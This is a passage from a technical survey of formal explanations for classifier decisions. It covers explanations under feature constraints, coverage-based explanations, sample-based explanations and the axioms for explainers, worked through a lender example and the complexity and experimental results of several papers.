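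Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units on images and up to 8 layers on medical data, with time limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. Without guiding or fixing, the method never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new versions handled much deeper networks, and the hybrid was usually the fastest or second fastest. The new versions also outperformed VeriX on images, but VeriX was slightly faster on a heart attack dataset with 13 features. VeriX+ ran only on the simpler benchmarks, so the comparison with it is incomplete.

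The guarantee improves on distance-restricted methods because it holds for every instance that satisfies the formula, however far it is from x. But the formula may not cover much more than x. The fastest interpolation procedure usually did not generalize at all, so speed alone is a poor measure of success. Subset-minimality does not apply to such formulas, and Kolárik and colleagues do not prove a corresponding property. The formulas can also take up megabytes, so people need further tools to interpret them.

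The MNIST examples also show why feature sets are poorly suited to images. When VeriX let the free pixels take any value, only a few isolated pixels could turn black. When it limited the change to each free pixel to ε = 0.05, many pixels could darken, but the change was barely visible.

### Training a network to explain itself

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training the network to output a set of features along with its prediction. The network scores each feature between 0 and 1, and the set contains the features that score at least 0.5. During training, the program keeps these features, replaces the values of the others, and runs the network again. Training penalizes wrong predictions, a different class in the second run, and large sets.

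To imitate distance-restricted sufficiency, the program chooses the replacement values with an adversarial attack within ε = 0.12. The table shows the results on three image datasets. The third column gives the share of test images for which the attack failed to change the decision while the set was held fixed.

| Dataset | Features in the set | Attack failed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
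|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

Producing a set takes less than a millisecond, but its sufficiency is not proved, only tested with an attack that can miss counterexamples. On ImageNet, the attack found counterexamples for about 19% of the images, so the sets for those images are not sufficient. Training encourages small sets but does not guarantee minimal ones.

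The small sets may also reflect the network's robustness more than the choice of pixels. Training against attacks tends to make a network robust, and if it is robust within ε, the empty set is sufficient too. The tests on ordinary MNIST networks also suggest this. A heuristic called SIS, which does not aim for this kind of sufficiency, selected 2.4% of the pixels, and the attack failed for 98.1% of those sets. Running the attack with no pixels fixed would show how much the selection contributes.

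Training and verification can be combined. The network outputs a set, and a verifier checks it with a single query instead of searching for one. A successful check proves that the set is sufficient within ε. For networks as large as those used on ImageNet, however, an exact solver probably cannot complete even that one query.

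## Excluding impossible and unlikely inputs

A common objection to checking explanations over the whole feature space is that it is too strict, because impossible inputs, such as a pregnant man, count as counterexamples. Restricting the check to possible inputs makes explanations shorter, often with little extra computation, but the guarantee then depends on knowing which inputs are possible.

In the lender example, {f1, f3} (a job and a guarantor) failed the check because of a single counterexample, (1,0,1,0), an applicant with neither savings nor collateral. If guarantors sign only for people with savings, then f3 = 1 implies f2 = 1, and this applicant cannot exist. The lender therefore approves every possible applicant with a job and a guarantor, but a check over the whole feature space would still reject {f1, f3}.

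### Explanations under constraints

An instance is possible if it satisfies every constraint in a set C. A set S is sufficient under C for a possible instance x when every possible completion of S gets the same class as x. A constrained explanation is a subset-minimal set that is sufficient under C.

Under the guarantor rule, the approval of (1,1,1,1) has three constrained explanations: {f1, f2}, {f3, f4} and {f1, f3}. The first two are also its only ordinary abductive explanations. Any set that is sufficient over the whole feature space is also sufficient under C, so every ordinary explanation contains a constrained one, and the shortest constrained explanation is never longer than the shortest ordinary one. But a constrained explanation need not be part of an ordinary one, as {f1, f3} shows.

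If a computer can quickly test whether an instance satisfies C, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is still co-NP-complete. A counterexample is now a completion that satisfies C and has a different class, and it can still be verified quickly. Adding features to a sufficient set still leaves it sufficient, so the deletion algorithm finds a constrained explanation with n oracle calls. The only change is that each query to the solver must include C.

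### Moving the constraints into the classifier

Cooper and Marques-Silva show that, for a positive decision, explaining κ under C is the same as explaining the classifier "κ or not C" without constraints. The new classifier puts every impossible instance in class 1, so none of them can be a counterexample.

Their example is a medicine that doctors may prescribe to everyone who has the flu except pregnant women. Alice is pregnant and did not get it. Her pregnancy explains this by itself, and there is no need to add that she is a woman. Bob got the medicine, and his prescription has two explanations:

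- he has the flu and is not pregnant
- he has the flu and is a man

The second explanation includes gender, although the rule "flu and not pregnant" does not. Here "κ or not C" is "(flu and not pregnant) or (pregnant and a man)". When we fix that Bob has the flu and is a man, this becomes "not pregnant or pregnant", which is always true, so the explanation is valid. It would fail over the whole feature space, because a pregnant man would not get the medicine under the rule.

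The explanations also stay the same if the doctors write the rule as "flu, and not both pregnant and a woman". Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, require that an explanation not depend on how the classifier treats impossible inputs. This is reasonable for trained classifiers, because the training data contain no such inputs, so the classifier's output on them is accidental.

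For a negative decision, the impossible instances must go into class 0, so the classifier to explain is "κ and C". Cooper and Marques-Silva state their equivalence without restricting it to one kind of decision, but the restriction is necessary. Using the wrong version makes explanations much longer. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict how patients recover from head injuries, with a separate yes/no feature for each category of age, eye response and so on. For one positive prediction, the correct version gave an explanation with three conditions, ignoring the constraints gave one with four, and the wrong version, "κ and C", gave one that fixed all 25 category features.

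### Constraints that keep the check fast

The tautology criterion also applies to constrained classifiers, with "κ or not C" in place of κ. Whether the check is fast therefore depends on the classifier and the constraints together.

For a positive decision with a monotone score, testing the completion with every free feature at its lowest value is no longer enough, because the constraints may make that completion impossible. Cooper and Marques-Silva show that the problem remains polynomial if the constraints are min-closed, meaning that whenever two instances satisfy them, so does the instance that takes the lower of the two values for each feature. One possible completion is then lowest on every feature, and an algorithm can find it by raising only the values that the constraints force up. For {f1, f3}, the guarantor rule forces f2 up to 1 and leaves f4 at 0, so running the classifier on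 (1,1,1,0) confirms the set.

The constraint "f1 or f2" is not min-closed, because it allows (1,0) and (0,1) but not their minimum, (0,0). Constraints like this make even a simple vote hard to explain. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if more than t features are 1, and each feature is a point in a network. For every link, a constraint requires at least one of its two ends to be 1. The fewest features that can be 1 is the size of a smallest vertex cover, so the empty set explains a positive decision exactly when every vertex cover has more than t points. Deciding this is co-NP-complete, although the same classifier without constraints is linear and easy to explain.

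For negative decisions with a monotone score, the constraints must be max-closed, which is the same condition with higher values instead of lower ones. For positive decisions with a submodular score, the constraints must satisfy both conditions. The rule that years of employment cannot exceed age satisfies both. But when several yes/no features encode one category, exactly one of them must be 1, and this constraint satisfies neither condition.

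### Redundant explanations

Constraints can shorten explanations but also greatly increase their number. Cooper and Amgoud give an extreme case, which we can picture as an application form with 30 yes/no checks and a summary field. The summary is 1 exactly when the applicant passes at least 15 checks, and the classifier outputs the summary. For an applicant who passes every check, {summary} is an explanation. But any 15 passed checks force the summary to be 1, so each set of 15 checks is also a constrained explanation. There are more than 155 million such sets, as with the majority vote on 30 features, and {summary} makes them all redundant.

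The number of explanations grew less sharply when Gorji and Rubin explained a decision tree that recognizes wins at noughts and crosses. One winning board had 8 explanations without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both symbols, and 46 when the players also had to take turns.

Cooper and Amgoud remove the redundancy by comparing what the explanations cover. The coverage of S is the set of possible instances that agree with x on S. A coverage-based explanation is a set that is sufficient under C and whose coverage is not strictly contained in the coverage of another such set. In the examples so far:

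- {summary} covers everyone who passes at least 15 checks, so it replaces all the sets of 15.
- "Flu and not pregnant" covers all men with the flu and many women, so it replaces "flu and a man".
- {f1, f2} covers four kinds of applicant, including the two that {f1, f3} covers, so {f1, f3} drops out.

Subset-minimal coverage-based explanations are the same as abductive explanations when there are no constraints. Constraints can give two different sets identical coverage, in which case Cooper and Amgoud's strictest version keeps only one of them.

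Greater coverage can make an explanation longer. In the head injury example, the three-condition explanation required the patient to be in the first of seven age groups. The four-condition one required only that the patient not be in the sixth or seventh, so it covered more patients. Gorji and Rubin return both because they see no general reason to prefer coverage to brevity.

Coverage can also reveal a dependence that is not apparent from the classifier's formula. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, describe an adoption agency whose rule uses three facts: whether each parent has the same race as the child, and whether the parents have the same race as each other. The agency approves a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does but they match each other. When all three people have the same race, the explanation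 over the whole feature space is that both parents match the child. But if any two of the three facts are true, so is the third. Among possible families, the rule therefore approves exactly the couples who share a race, and the only coverage-based explanation for this decision is that the parents have the same race as each other.

Ignoring constraints can also make a fair decision look unfair. Suppose a training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. If we ignore constraints, the explanation for accepting someone includes both that they are unemployed and that they are not on maternity leave. But only employed people can be on maternity leave, so being unemployed is enough to explain the decision.

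### Why coverage is harder to test

To confirm that a sufficient set is coverage-based, we have to check that every set with strictly greater coverage has a counterexample showing that it is not sufficient. This check has the "for every ... there exists ..." form of a Π2 problem, and Cooper and Amgoud prove that it is Π2-complete.

The following reduction is a slightly simplified version of theirs. Take a formula φ(w, z) and ask whether every setting of w has a setting of z that makes φ true. Create two features, ai and bi, for each variable wi, one feature for each variable in z, and one extra feature e. The constraints are:

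- If e = 1, every ai and bi is 1.
- If e = 0, exactly one of ai and bi is 1 for each i.

The classifier outputs 1 if e = 1 or if φ(w, z) is false, where wi = ai. The instance to explain has every feature equal to 1, and the candidate is {e}, which is sufficient.

A rival must cover every possible instance with e = 1. The z features can take any value there, so the rival cannot fix any of them. To cover more than {e}, it must also cover an instance with e = 0, so it cannot contain e or both features of a pair. If it contains neither feature of some pair, we can add one, and it will still be sufficient and cover more than {e}. We therefore only need to consider rivals with one feature from each pair. Each encodes a setting of w, where ai means "wi is true" and bi means "wi is false". A counterexample to the rival is a setting of z that makes φ true for this w. So {e} is coverage-based exactly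 when every w has such a z.

For example, let φ be "w1 and z1". If w1 is false, no value of z1 makes φ true, so the rival {b1} is sufficient. It covers four possible instances and {e} covers only two, so {e} is not coverage-based.

An algorithm can find a coverage-based explanation by starting with the full set of features and repeatedly switching to a rival that covers more. Cooper and Amgoud prove that n tests are enough, but each test is a Π2-complete problem, whereas finding an ordinary constrained explanation takes n calls to a SAT solver. The fairness question of whether a decision has a minimal coverage-based explanation without protected features may be harder still. Cooper and Bousdira place it one level above Σ2, but it is not known to be complete for that level.

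### Rules learned from data

Often nobody has written down which inputs are possible. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses a MaxSAT solver to extract constraints from a dataset, in the form of if-then rules that have no exceptions in the training data. One such rule in census data is "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". The table shows how these rules changed the average size of the smallest explanations for decision lists.

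| Dataset | Abductive, before | Abductive, after | Contrastive, before | Contrastive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Compas | 5.65 | 3.74 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

Contrastive explanations got longer because a change now has to lead to a possible instance. If the rules require that a man who lives outside a family be separated, then changing his status to married requires changing his relationship as well. The longer explanation is more useful because the shorter one describes a change that nobody could make.

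The rules sometimes made the solver faster and did not make it much slower in other cases. The average time to find an abductive explanation fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds for neural networks with binary weights and was nearly unchanged for boosted trees.

Yu and colleagues also reassessed explanations from heuristic tools. For decision lists, the share of correct explanations rose from 24% to 74% for Anchors and from 49% to 92% for SHAP. Many of the errors found over the whole feature space therefore depended on inputs that contradict the data. This is good evidence for the objection, but it does not fully justify the tools, because a combination of feature values absent from a dataset may still occur later.

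The rules can be wrong. On test data, they were about 99% accurate on average. With about 2,000 rules per dataset, a new instance would violate about 20 on average, although a few unusual instances might account for most of the violations. An explanation's guarantee does not hold for an instance that violates any of the rules the explanation uses. Yu and colleagues therefore provide an algorithm that tries removing each rule in turn and reports a minimal set on which the explanation relies. The lender could then say "a job and a guarantor, given that guarantors only sign for people with savings", and an auditor could investigate that rule.

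### Likely inputs

For images, the inputs to exclude are usually possible but look like nothing the classifier will ever see. The distance limit ε in work on neural networks is a crude way to exclude them, since it also excludes ordinary photographs that may be far from x. *Hard to Explain* replaces the constraints with a detector π, a second classifier that outputs 1 for inputs it classifies as realistic. A set is sufficient relative to π if every completion that π accepts gets the same class as x.

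Formally, π is another constraint, but in practice it is often a neural network, because recognizing realistic inputs can be harder than classifying them. *Hard to Explain* proves that explaining a simple classifier with such a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector alone. To see why, take any network g that puts x in class 1. Let the detector accept only x and the inputs that g puts in class 0, and let the classifier be a small decision tree that outputs 1 only for x. A counterexample to S is an input that agrees with x on S and is in class 0 according to g. So checking S for the tree with this detector is the same as checking S for g, which is co-NP-complete.

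The table compares the complexity of three questions with and without a neural network as the detector.

| Question | Decision tree | Tree with detector | Linear model | Linear model with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes alter the decision? | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | Σ2-complete | polynomial | Σ2-complete |
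| How many accepted completions change the decision? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A simpler detector can avoid this added complexity. If the classifier and the detector are both decision trees, an algorithm can combine them into a single tree of polynomial size by attaching a copy of the classifier to each accepting leaf of the detector and giving every rejecting leaf the class of x. *Hard to Explain* claims the same result for free decision diagrams, but this claim is false unless P = NP. A detector diagram can require certain features to be equal, and checking explanations under such equalities is already co-NP-complete for decision diagrams.

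Two linear models cannot be merged either, assuming P ≠ NP. Like the ensemble of two linear models, they can force a sum to equal an exact target, so the question about k changes becomes NP-complete.

Later work by Bassan and colleagues uses probabilities instead of a yes/no detector. Since estimating the true distribution is often infeasible, they also consider the distribution given by a finite dataset. Even then, finding a subset-minimal set that preserves one decision with a required probability is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. Finding a subset-minimal set takes polynomial time if it only has to reach that probability on average over all instances.

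### When the constraints are wrong

Constraints that are too weak are safer than constraints that are too strong. If C allows some impossible inputs, an explanation may contain unnecessary features, but it still holds for every real input. If C excludes inputs that occur, the explanation can be false. For example, if one guarantor signs for an applicant who has no savings, (1,0,1,0) becomes a real application, and the lender rejects it despite the job and the guarantor. An explanation that holds over the whole feature space cannot fail in this way.

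Constraints that follow from the encoding are the safest, because a program generates the features and can enforce them. Even constraints based on facts about the world are less certain to hold in the data. For example, a typing error in a hospital's database can list a male patient as pregnant, and the classifier will still classify that record.

A learned detector is the hardest kind of constraint to defend. *Hard to Explain* treats it as only an approximation of the realistic inputs, and detecting unrealistic ones is difficult in both theory and practice. A network also has no list of rules that an auditor could question. If an applicant constructs a counterexample, the bank can reply that its detector classified the case as unrealistic, and the applicant can do little to dispute this without finding a real person who fits the description.

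## Checking against a sample of inputs

A lender can also require an explanation to hold only for a list of actual applications, such as last year's. Checking the explanation then takes polynomial time for any classifier, because a program only has to read through the list. However, the explanation may not hold for applicants who are not on the list.

A sample is a list of m instances and the class κ gives each one. For an instance x in the sample, a set S of features is a sample-based explanation if every listed instance that agrees with x on S has the same class as x. It is minimal if no proper subset of S has this property. The sample may be the training data, a record of past decisions, or generated instances, as in LIME and Anchors.

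### The algorithm and its cost

To check S, a program compares each row of the sample with x on the features in S. A row that agrees with x on all of them but has a different class is a counterexample. If there is none, S passes. With m rows and n features, this takes at most mn comparisons, so the running time is O(mn), meaning at most a constant times mn. The deletion algorithm runs this check once per feature, so it finds a minimal explanation in O(mn²) time, as Cooper and Amgoud show. For 10,000 applications with 50 features, that is about 500,000 comparisons for one check and 25 million for a minimal explanation. The program uses only the recorded decisions, so the method also works when the classifier is a black box.

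A sample is a special kind of constraint that allows only the listed instances. Checking an explanation under constraints is co-NP-complete in general, because a short formula can allow an enormous number of instances. With 100 binary features, the formula "f1 or f2" allows about 10³⁰ of them. A sample lists every instance it allows, so going through them all takes time linear in the length of the list.

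For the classifier from the hardness proof, κ(v, z) = φ(v) and z, confirming the empty set meant proving φ unsatisfiable. The sample-based check instead tries at most m assignments, so it accepts the empty set unless one of the listed rows satisfies φ and has z = 1.

### Two explanations that conflict

Cooper and Amgoud's own example uses the lender's formula, κ = (f1 and f2) or (f3 and f4), and a sample of six instances.

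| f1 (job) | f2 (savings) | f3 (guarantor) | f4 (collateral) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the approved applicant (1,1,1,1), the set {f1 = 1} passes because both applicants with a job in the sample are in class 1. Over the whole feature space, it fails on (1,0,0,0), an applicant with only a job. The sample contains nobody with a job but no savings, so the check can't show that a job alone is not enough. The other minimal explanation on the sample, {f3 = 1, f4 = 1}, is also valid over the whole feature space.

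For the rejected applicant (0,1,0,0), the set {f4 = 0} passes, because both sampled applicants without collateral are in class 0. The lender would therefore tell one applicant that having a job guarantees approval, and another that having no collateral guarantees rejection. But someone with only a job and savings, (1,1,0,0), meets both conditions. The lender approves this person, so {f4 = 0} is wrong too.

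Such a conflict can't occur over the whole feature space. If sufficient reasons for two different decisions both applied to one instance, κ would have to put that instance in two classes. Cooper and Amgoud call this absence of conflict coherence and use animals to show how it can fail. If a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, then a platypus, which does both, would have to be both a mammal and not a mammal.

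### Why the conflict is unavoidable

Amgoud and colleagues ask whether a better method of choosing explanations could prevent such conflicts. They define an explainer as a function that takes a sample and one of its instances and returns a set of explanations, and they propose ten axioms for explainers. Five of them matter here:

- **Feasibility:** an explanation contains only feature values that the instance has.
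- **Validity:** no row of the sample is a counterexample to it.
- **Success:** every instance in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- **Coherence:** explanations of different decisions never apply to the same instance, whether or not it is in the sample.
- **Irreducibility:** removing any feature from an explanation gives it a counterexample in the sample.

No explainer can satisfy feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility on every sample. Amgoud and colleagues prove this with a sample of three rows and three classes. Adding one rejected applicant, (0,0,1,0), to the lender's sample gives another sample on which no explainer can satisfy all four.

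The proof first shows that validity follows from feasibility, success and coherence. Suppose an explanation E of x had a counterexample y in the sample. Then y also has an explanation, by success, and that explanation applies to y, by feasibility. Since E applies to y as well, two explanations of different decisions apply to the same instance, which violates coherence.

Now consider two applicants in the enlarged sample:

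1. The applicant (1,1,0,1) is approved, and (0,1,0,1), who differs only on f1, is rejected. Every valid explanation of the approval must therefore contain f1. Since {f1 = 1} is already valid, irreducibility rules out anything larger.
2. The applicant (0,0,1,0) is rejected, and (0,0,1,1), who differs only on f4, is approved. By the same reasoning, the only possible explanation of the rejection is {f4 = 0}.

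By success, the explainer must return both. They both apply to (1,1,0,0), so it is not coherent.

Success is easy to satisfy for tabular data because the full set of features is always sufficient. For texts or molecules, even the full input may not be sufficient when an explanation is a part of the input and has to guarantee the class of every input that contains it. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of the positive review "great", which is contained in the negative review "not great". They found such pairs in nine of the ten datasets of texts, proteins and molecules they checked. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are contained in a molecule of the other class. These molecules have no sufficient explanation for any classifier that fits the labels.

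### Repairs

No explainer can satisfy all of the axioms. Some earlier explainers violate success, which leaves some applicants without an explanation. Amgoud and colleagues prefer to drop irreducibility rather than success or coherence, because the law may require an explanation for everyone and incoherent explanations include false ones. They propose two explainers that run in polynomial time.

The **irrefutable explainer** keeps a sample-based explanation E of an instance x only if no sample-based explanation of a different decision can apply to the same instance as E. There can be exponentially many such rivals, but a program needs to test only one for each row y of a different class. This rival contains all of y's values except those on features in E where x and y differ. Any other explanation of y that is compatible with E must also leave out those features, so it is a subset of this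 rival. If the subset passes on the sample, the larger set does too. Testing m rivals in O(mn) time each takes O(m²n) in total, a factor of n below the O(m²n²) bound that Amgoud and colleagues state.

On the lender's original six rows, this method gives a poor result for (1,1,1,1):

| Set | Rival on the sample | Irrefutable? | True over the feature space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {f1 = 1, f2 = 1} | {f2 = 1, f3 = 0, f4 = 0} | no | yes |
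| {f3 = 1, f4 = 1} | {f1 = 0, f2 = 1} | no | yes |
| {f1 = 1, f4 = 1} | none | yes | **no** |

Both true abductive explanations are excluded because they conflict with explanations that are false but have no counterexample in the sample. The only minimal irrefutable explanation is {f1 = 1, f4 = 1}, which is itself false, since (1,0,0,1) is a counterexample outside the sample. Coherence therefore prevents explanations from contradicting each other, but they can still be wrong. If the sample contained the whole feature space, the irrefutable explanations would be exactly the sufficient reasons.

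The **surrogate explainer** fits a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, that agrees with κ on every row of the sample. It then computes explanations of the tree over the whole feature space. A suitable tree with at most m − 1 tests always exists. The explanations are coherent because they are all true of the tree, but they may not be true of κ.

A tree with two tests fits the six applicants. It approves anyone who has a job or has no savings. Its explanation for approving (0,0,1,1) is {f2 = 0}, so the applicant supposedly got the loan for having no savings. Another tree fits the same six rows by approving people who have collateral and either a job or a guarantor. Its explanation, {f3 = 1, f4 = 1}, is more sensible, but there is no reason in the sample to prefer this tree.

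The irrefutable explainer also relies on an implicit guess about unlisted instances. Amgoud and colleagues prove that any coherent choice of explanations covering the whole sample has a surrogate for which all the explanations are true. This surrogate is a decision list with at most one rule per row.

The table compares the options.

| Explainer | Success | Coherence | Irreducibility | Includes every true sufficient reason |
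|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sample-based explanations | yes | no | no | yes |
| Minimal ones only | yes | no | yes | no |
| Irrefutable | yes | yes | no | no |
| Surrogate | yes | yes | no | no |

Amgoud and colleagues apply these explainers to a dataset of 101 zoo animals, with 16 features and seven classes such as mammal and bird. They assume a classifier that classifies all 101 correctly. A minimal explanation for the antelope is that it gives milk, and one for the crow is that it has feathers. No animal in the dataset has both features, but the two explanations are incoherent because they are compatible and support different classes, mammal and bird.

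The irrefutable explanation found for the antelope has 14 features, including that it has four legs and a tail and is not venomous. It leaves out only whether the animal has fins and whether it is domestic, and removing any of the 14 would make it refutable. The surrogate tree tests for milk first. Its explanation for the antelope is milk alone, and its explanation for the crow is feathers and the absence of milk. These explanations are short and coherent, and here the tree's predictions for unlisted animals happen to be sensible.

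### What happens as the sample grows

A true sufficient reason passes the check on every sample because it has no counterexamples. Adding rows to the sample can only remove sample-based explanations, and the ones it removes are always false. For (1,1,1,1), adding three more rejected applicants is enough to leave only the true abductive explanations.

| Sample | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| the six rows | {f1}, {f3, f4} |
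| and (1,0,0,0) | {f1, f2}, {f1, f3}, {f1, f4}, {f3, f4} |
| and (1,0,1,0) | {f1, f2}, {f1, f4}, {f3, f4} |
| and (1,0,0,1) | {f1, f2}, {f3, f4} |

The number of minimal explanations can rise as more rows are checked. Once {f1} fails, larger sets that contain it become minimal. These sets had all passed on the six rows, but they weren't minimal there because they contained an unnecessary feature.

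A counterexample in the sample therefore rules out an explanation for good, but an explanation that passes may still fail on a larger sample. With either of the two repaired explainers, however, a larger sample can remove a true explanation or bring back one that was missing.

*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) describes sample-based abductive explanations as optimistic, because they may need more features once inputs outside the sample are considered, and sample-based contrastive explanations as pessimistic, because they may need fewer. The change a contrastive explanation describes always works, because an instance in the sample with a different class proves it.

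### Faster algorithms and larger samples

Marques-Silva and colleagues also reduce the time for finding a minimal explanation from O(mn²) to O(mn). For each row of a different class, their algorithm counts the features on which the row differs from x. A set of features is sufficient on the sample exactly when it contains at least one differing feature for every such row. The algorithm starts with all features and tries dropping each one in turn, lowering the counts of the rows that differ from x on it. If a count reaches zero, the algorithm keeps the feature and restores the counts.

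| Feature tried | (0,1,0,0) | (0,1,0,1) | (0,1,1,0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 | 2 | |
| f1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | drop f1 |
| f2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | drop f2 |
| f3 | 1 | **0** | 1 | keep f3 |
| f4 | 1 | 1 | **0** | keep f4 |

The result is {f3, f4}. Each step only updates one count per row, so it takes m operations instead of a complete new check.

Contrastive explanations are easy to list from a sample. Each row of a different class gives one candidate, the set of features on which it differs from x. The minimal candidates are the contrastive explanations, so there are at most m of them. The duality with abductive explanations also holds on a sample. Here the contrastive explanations are {f1, f3} and {f1, f4}, and their minimal hitting sets, {f1} and {f3, f4}, are the abductive explanations.

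Finding a smallest explanation is still hard. A feature covers a row if the row and x have different values for it, and the task is to cover every row of a different class with as few features as possible. This is the set cover problem, so deciding whether k features are enough is NP-complete. Even a short sample can have exponentially many minimal explanations. If there are 50 rows to cover and each differs from x only on its own two features, shared with no other row, there are 2⁵⁰.

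| Task | On a sample | Over the whole feature space |
|---|---|---|
| Check a set | O(mn) | co-NP-complete |
| Find a minimal explanation | O(mn) | n oracle calls |
| List all contrastive explanations | O(m²n) | exponentially many in the worst case |
| Does a feature occur in any minimal explanation? | O(m²n) | Σ2-complete |
| Are k features enough? | NP-complete | Σ2-complete |

Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their algorithms on 30 datasets with 1,000 to over a million rows and 10 to 250 features. They explained the recorded labels, not the output of a trained classifier. For each dataset, they averaged the time over ten instances. The table gives the longest of these averages.

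| Task | Longest average time |
|---|---|
| One contrastive explanation | 16.3 s |
| All contrastive explanations | 31,176 s |
| One minimal abductive explanation | 71.3 s |
| One smallest abductive explanation | 66.8 s |
| 10,000 abductive explanations | 139.2 s |

Finding a smallest explanation is NP-complete, but with a MaxSAT solver it took no longer than finding a minimal one. However, all the times for abductive explanations exclude the time needed to compute the list of contrastive explanations they are derived from, which was more than 250 seconds on seven datasets and almost nine hours on the slowest. The O(mn) algorithm doesn't need that list, so someone who wants only one explanation could skip computing it.

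The experiments treat two values as equal only if they are identical, which is a problem for real-valued features. If no other applicant earns exactly $41,237, then {income} passes the check on the sample whatever the classifier does. Dividing incomes into ranges avoids this. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) instead lets the user decide when two values are close enough to count as equal.

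*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) allows an explanation to have counterexamples in the sample. It uses a constraint solver to learn the explanations as rules, which were more precise than those produced by Anchors.

### Feature scores from a sample

nuSHAP, a corrected version of SHAP described by Létoffé and colleagues, also checks sufficiency on a sample of inputs when the model is complex. It scores a feature by how often adding it to a set of other features makes the set sufficient, and estimating this takes too many checks to run each one on all inputs.

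When both tools used the same sampled instances, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds on handwritten digits and SHAP took 281, though SHAP was faster on several small datasets. Létoffé and colleagues also compared how the tools ranked the most important features, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The average agreement was 0.84 on the iris flower dataset, below 0.6 on most others and 0 on the digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for iris.

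A feature's corrected score is designed to be zero exactly when the feature occurs in no abductive explanation. When the scores are computed from a sample, this applies only to sample-based explanations, which can involve the wrong features.

### Whether a sample can explain a classifier

Amgoud and colleagues defend the use of samples by pointing out that developers also train classifiers on datasets. Developers then test a classifier on data they have held back, because one that fits its training data may not work on new applicants. A lender could test a sample-based explanation in the same way. An explanation that passed would be a tested prediction, but it still wouldn't be guaranteed to hold for every applicant.

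A more basic difficulty is that sample-based explanations depend only on the listed decisions, so any two classifiers that agree on the sample get the same explanations. The lender's κ and the tree that approves people without savings agree on all six applicants, so we can't tell from the explanations which of them the lender uses. If the sample is the training data, all classifiers that fit it perfectly have the same explanations, so these describe the data and nothing specific to the trained model.

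This can mislead an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses a sensitive feature. In an example by Cooper and Amgoud, a classifier outputs 1 exactly when f1 = 0 and ignores f2. The sample contains (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). For (0,1), the set {f2 = 1} is a minimal explanation because no other row has f2 = 1. Preferring explanations that cover more of the sample eliminates this one and still takes polynomial time. Explanations based on a sample can also omit a feature that matters. On the lender's six rows, no minimal explanation of (1,1,1,1) contains savings, although one of the two true explanations does.

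These objections don't apply when the listed decisions are the only ones in question. If a regulator wants to know whether a bank treated last year's applicants consistently, and the sample contains all of them, then "nobody with a job and savings was rejected" is a complete answer. The guarantee is misleading when the bank gives it to a new applicant, or chooses the sample and leaves out inconvenient cases.

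Someone who can query the classifier can do better by choosing rows that are likely to refute the explanation, but applicants usually can't do this. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only randomly drawn instances, with the classifier's decision and the explanation for each. Such an auditor can test an explanation only if other instances in the sample fall in the region where it applies. The paper proves that the number of instances needed grows as these regions become less probable, and that with many features the regions are often exponentially small.

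For example, if the features are independent coin flips, an explanation that fixes 30 of them applies to about one instance in a billion. In a sample of a million rows, it would probably apply only to x itself, so it would pass without being tested on any other row. A lender should therefore report how many rows each explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users who pool their decisions can't audit explanations in such cases, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

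## Allowing a small probability of error

Someone who can query the classifier can draw new completions at random and see how often the decision stays the same, instead of relying on a fixed list of past decisions. This suggests a weaker guarantee, that the stated features determine the decision with high probability rather than always. Explanations with this guarantee can be much shorter than strict ones. Computing the exact probability is often harder than checking a strict explanation, but estimating it from random completions is easy.

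### The δ-sufficient reason

A set S is a δ-sufficient reason for κ(x) if a random completion of S gets the same class as x with probability at least δ:

Pr(κ(z) = κ(x), given that z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

The probability depends on the assumed distribution of the free features. Unless stated otherwise, each free feature is equally likely to take any of its values, independently of the others. The probability is then the share of completions that keep the class, so setting δ = 1 gives an ordinary sufficient reason.

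For the lender's κ = (f1 and f2) or (f3 and f4) and the approved applicant (1,1,1,1), the probabilities are:

| Fixed features | Completions | Approved | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 7 | 7/16 |
| {f1} | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| {f1, f3} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {f1, f2} | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With δ = 0.6, a job alone explains the approval. With δ = 0.7, any two features are enough, but one is not. Above 0.75, only the strict explanations {f1, f2} and {f3, f4} remain. These numbers depend on the distribution. If 90% of applicants had savings and 90% had collateral, independently, {f1, f3} would preserve the approval with probability 0.99.

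### Why users want shorter explanations

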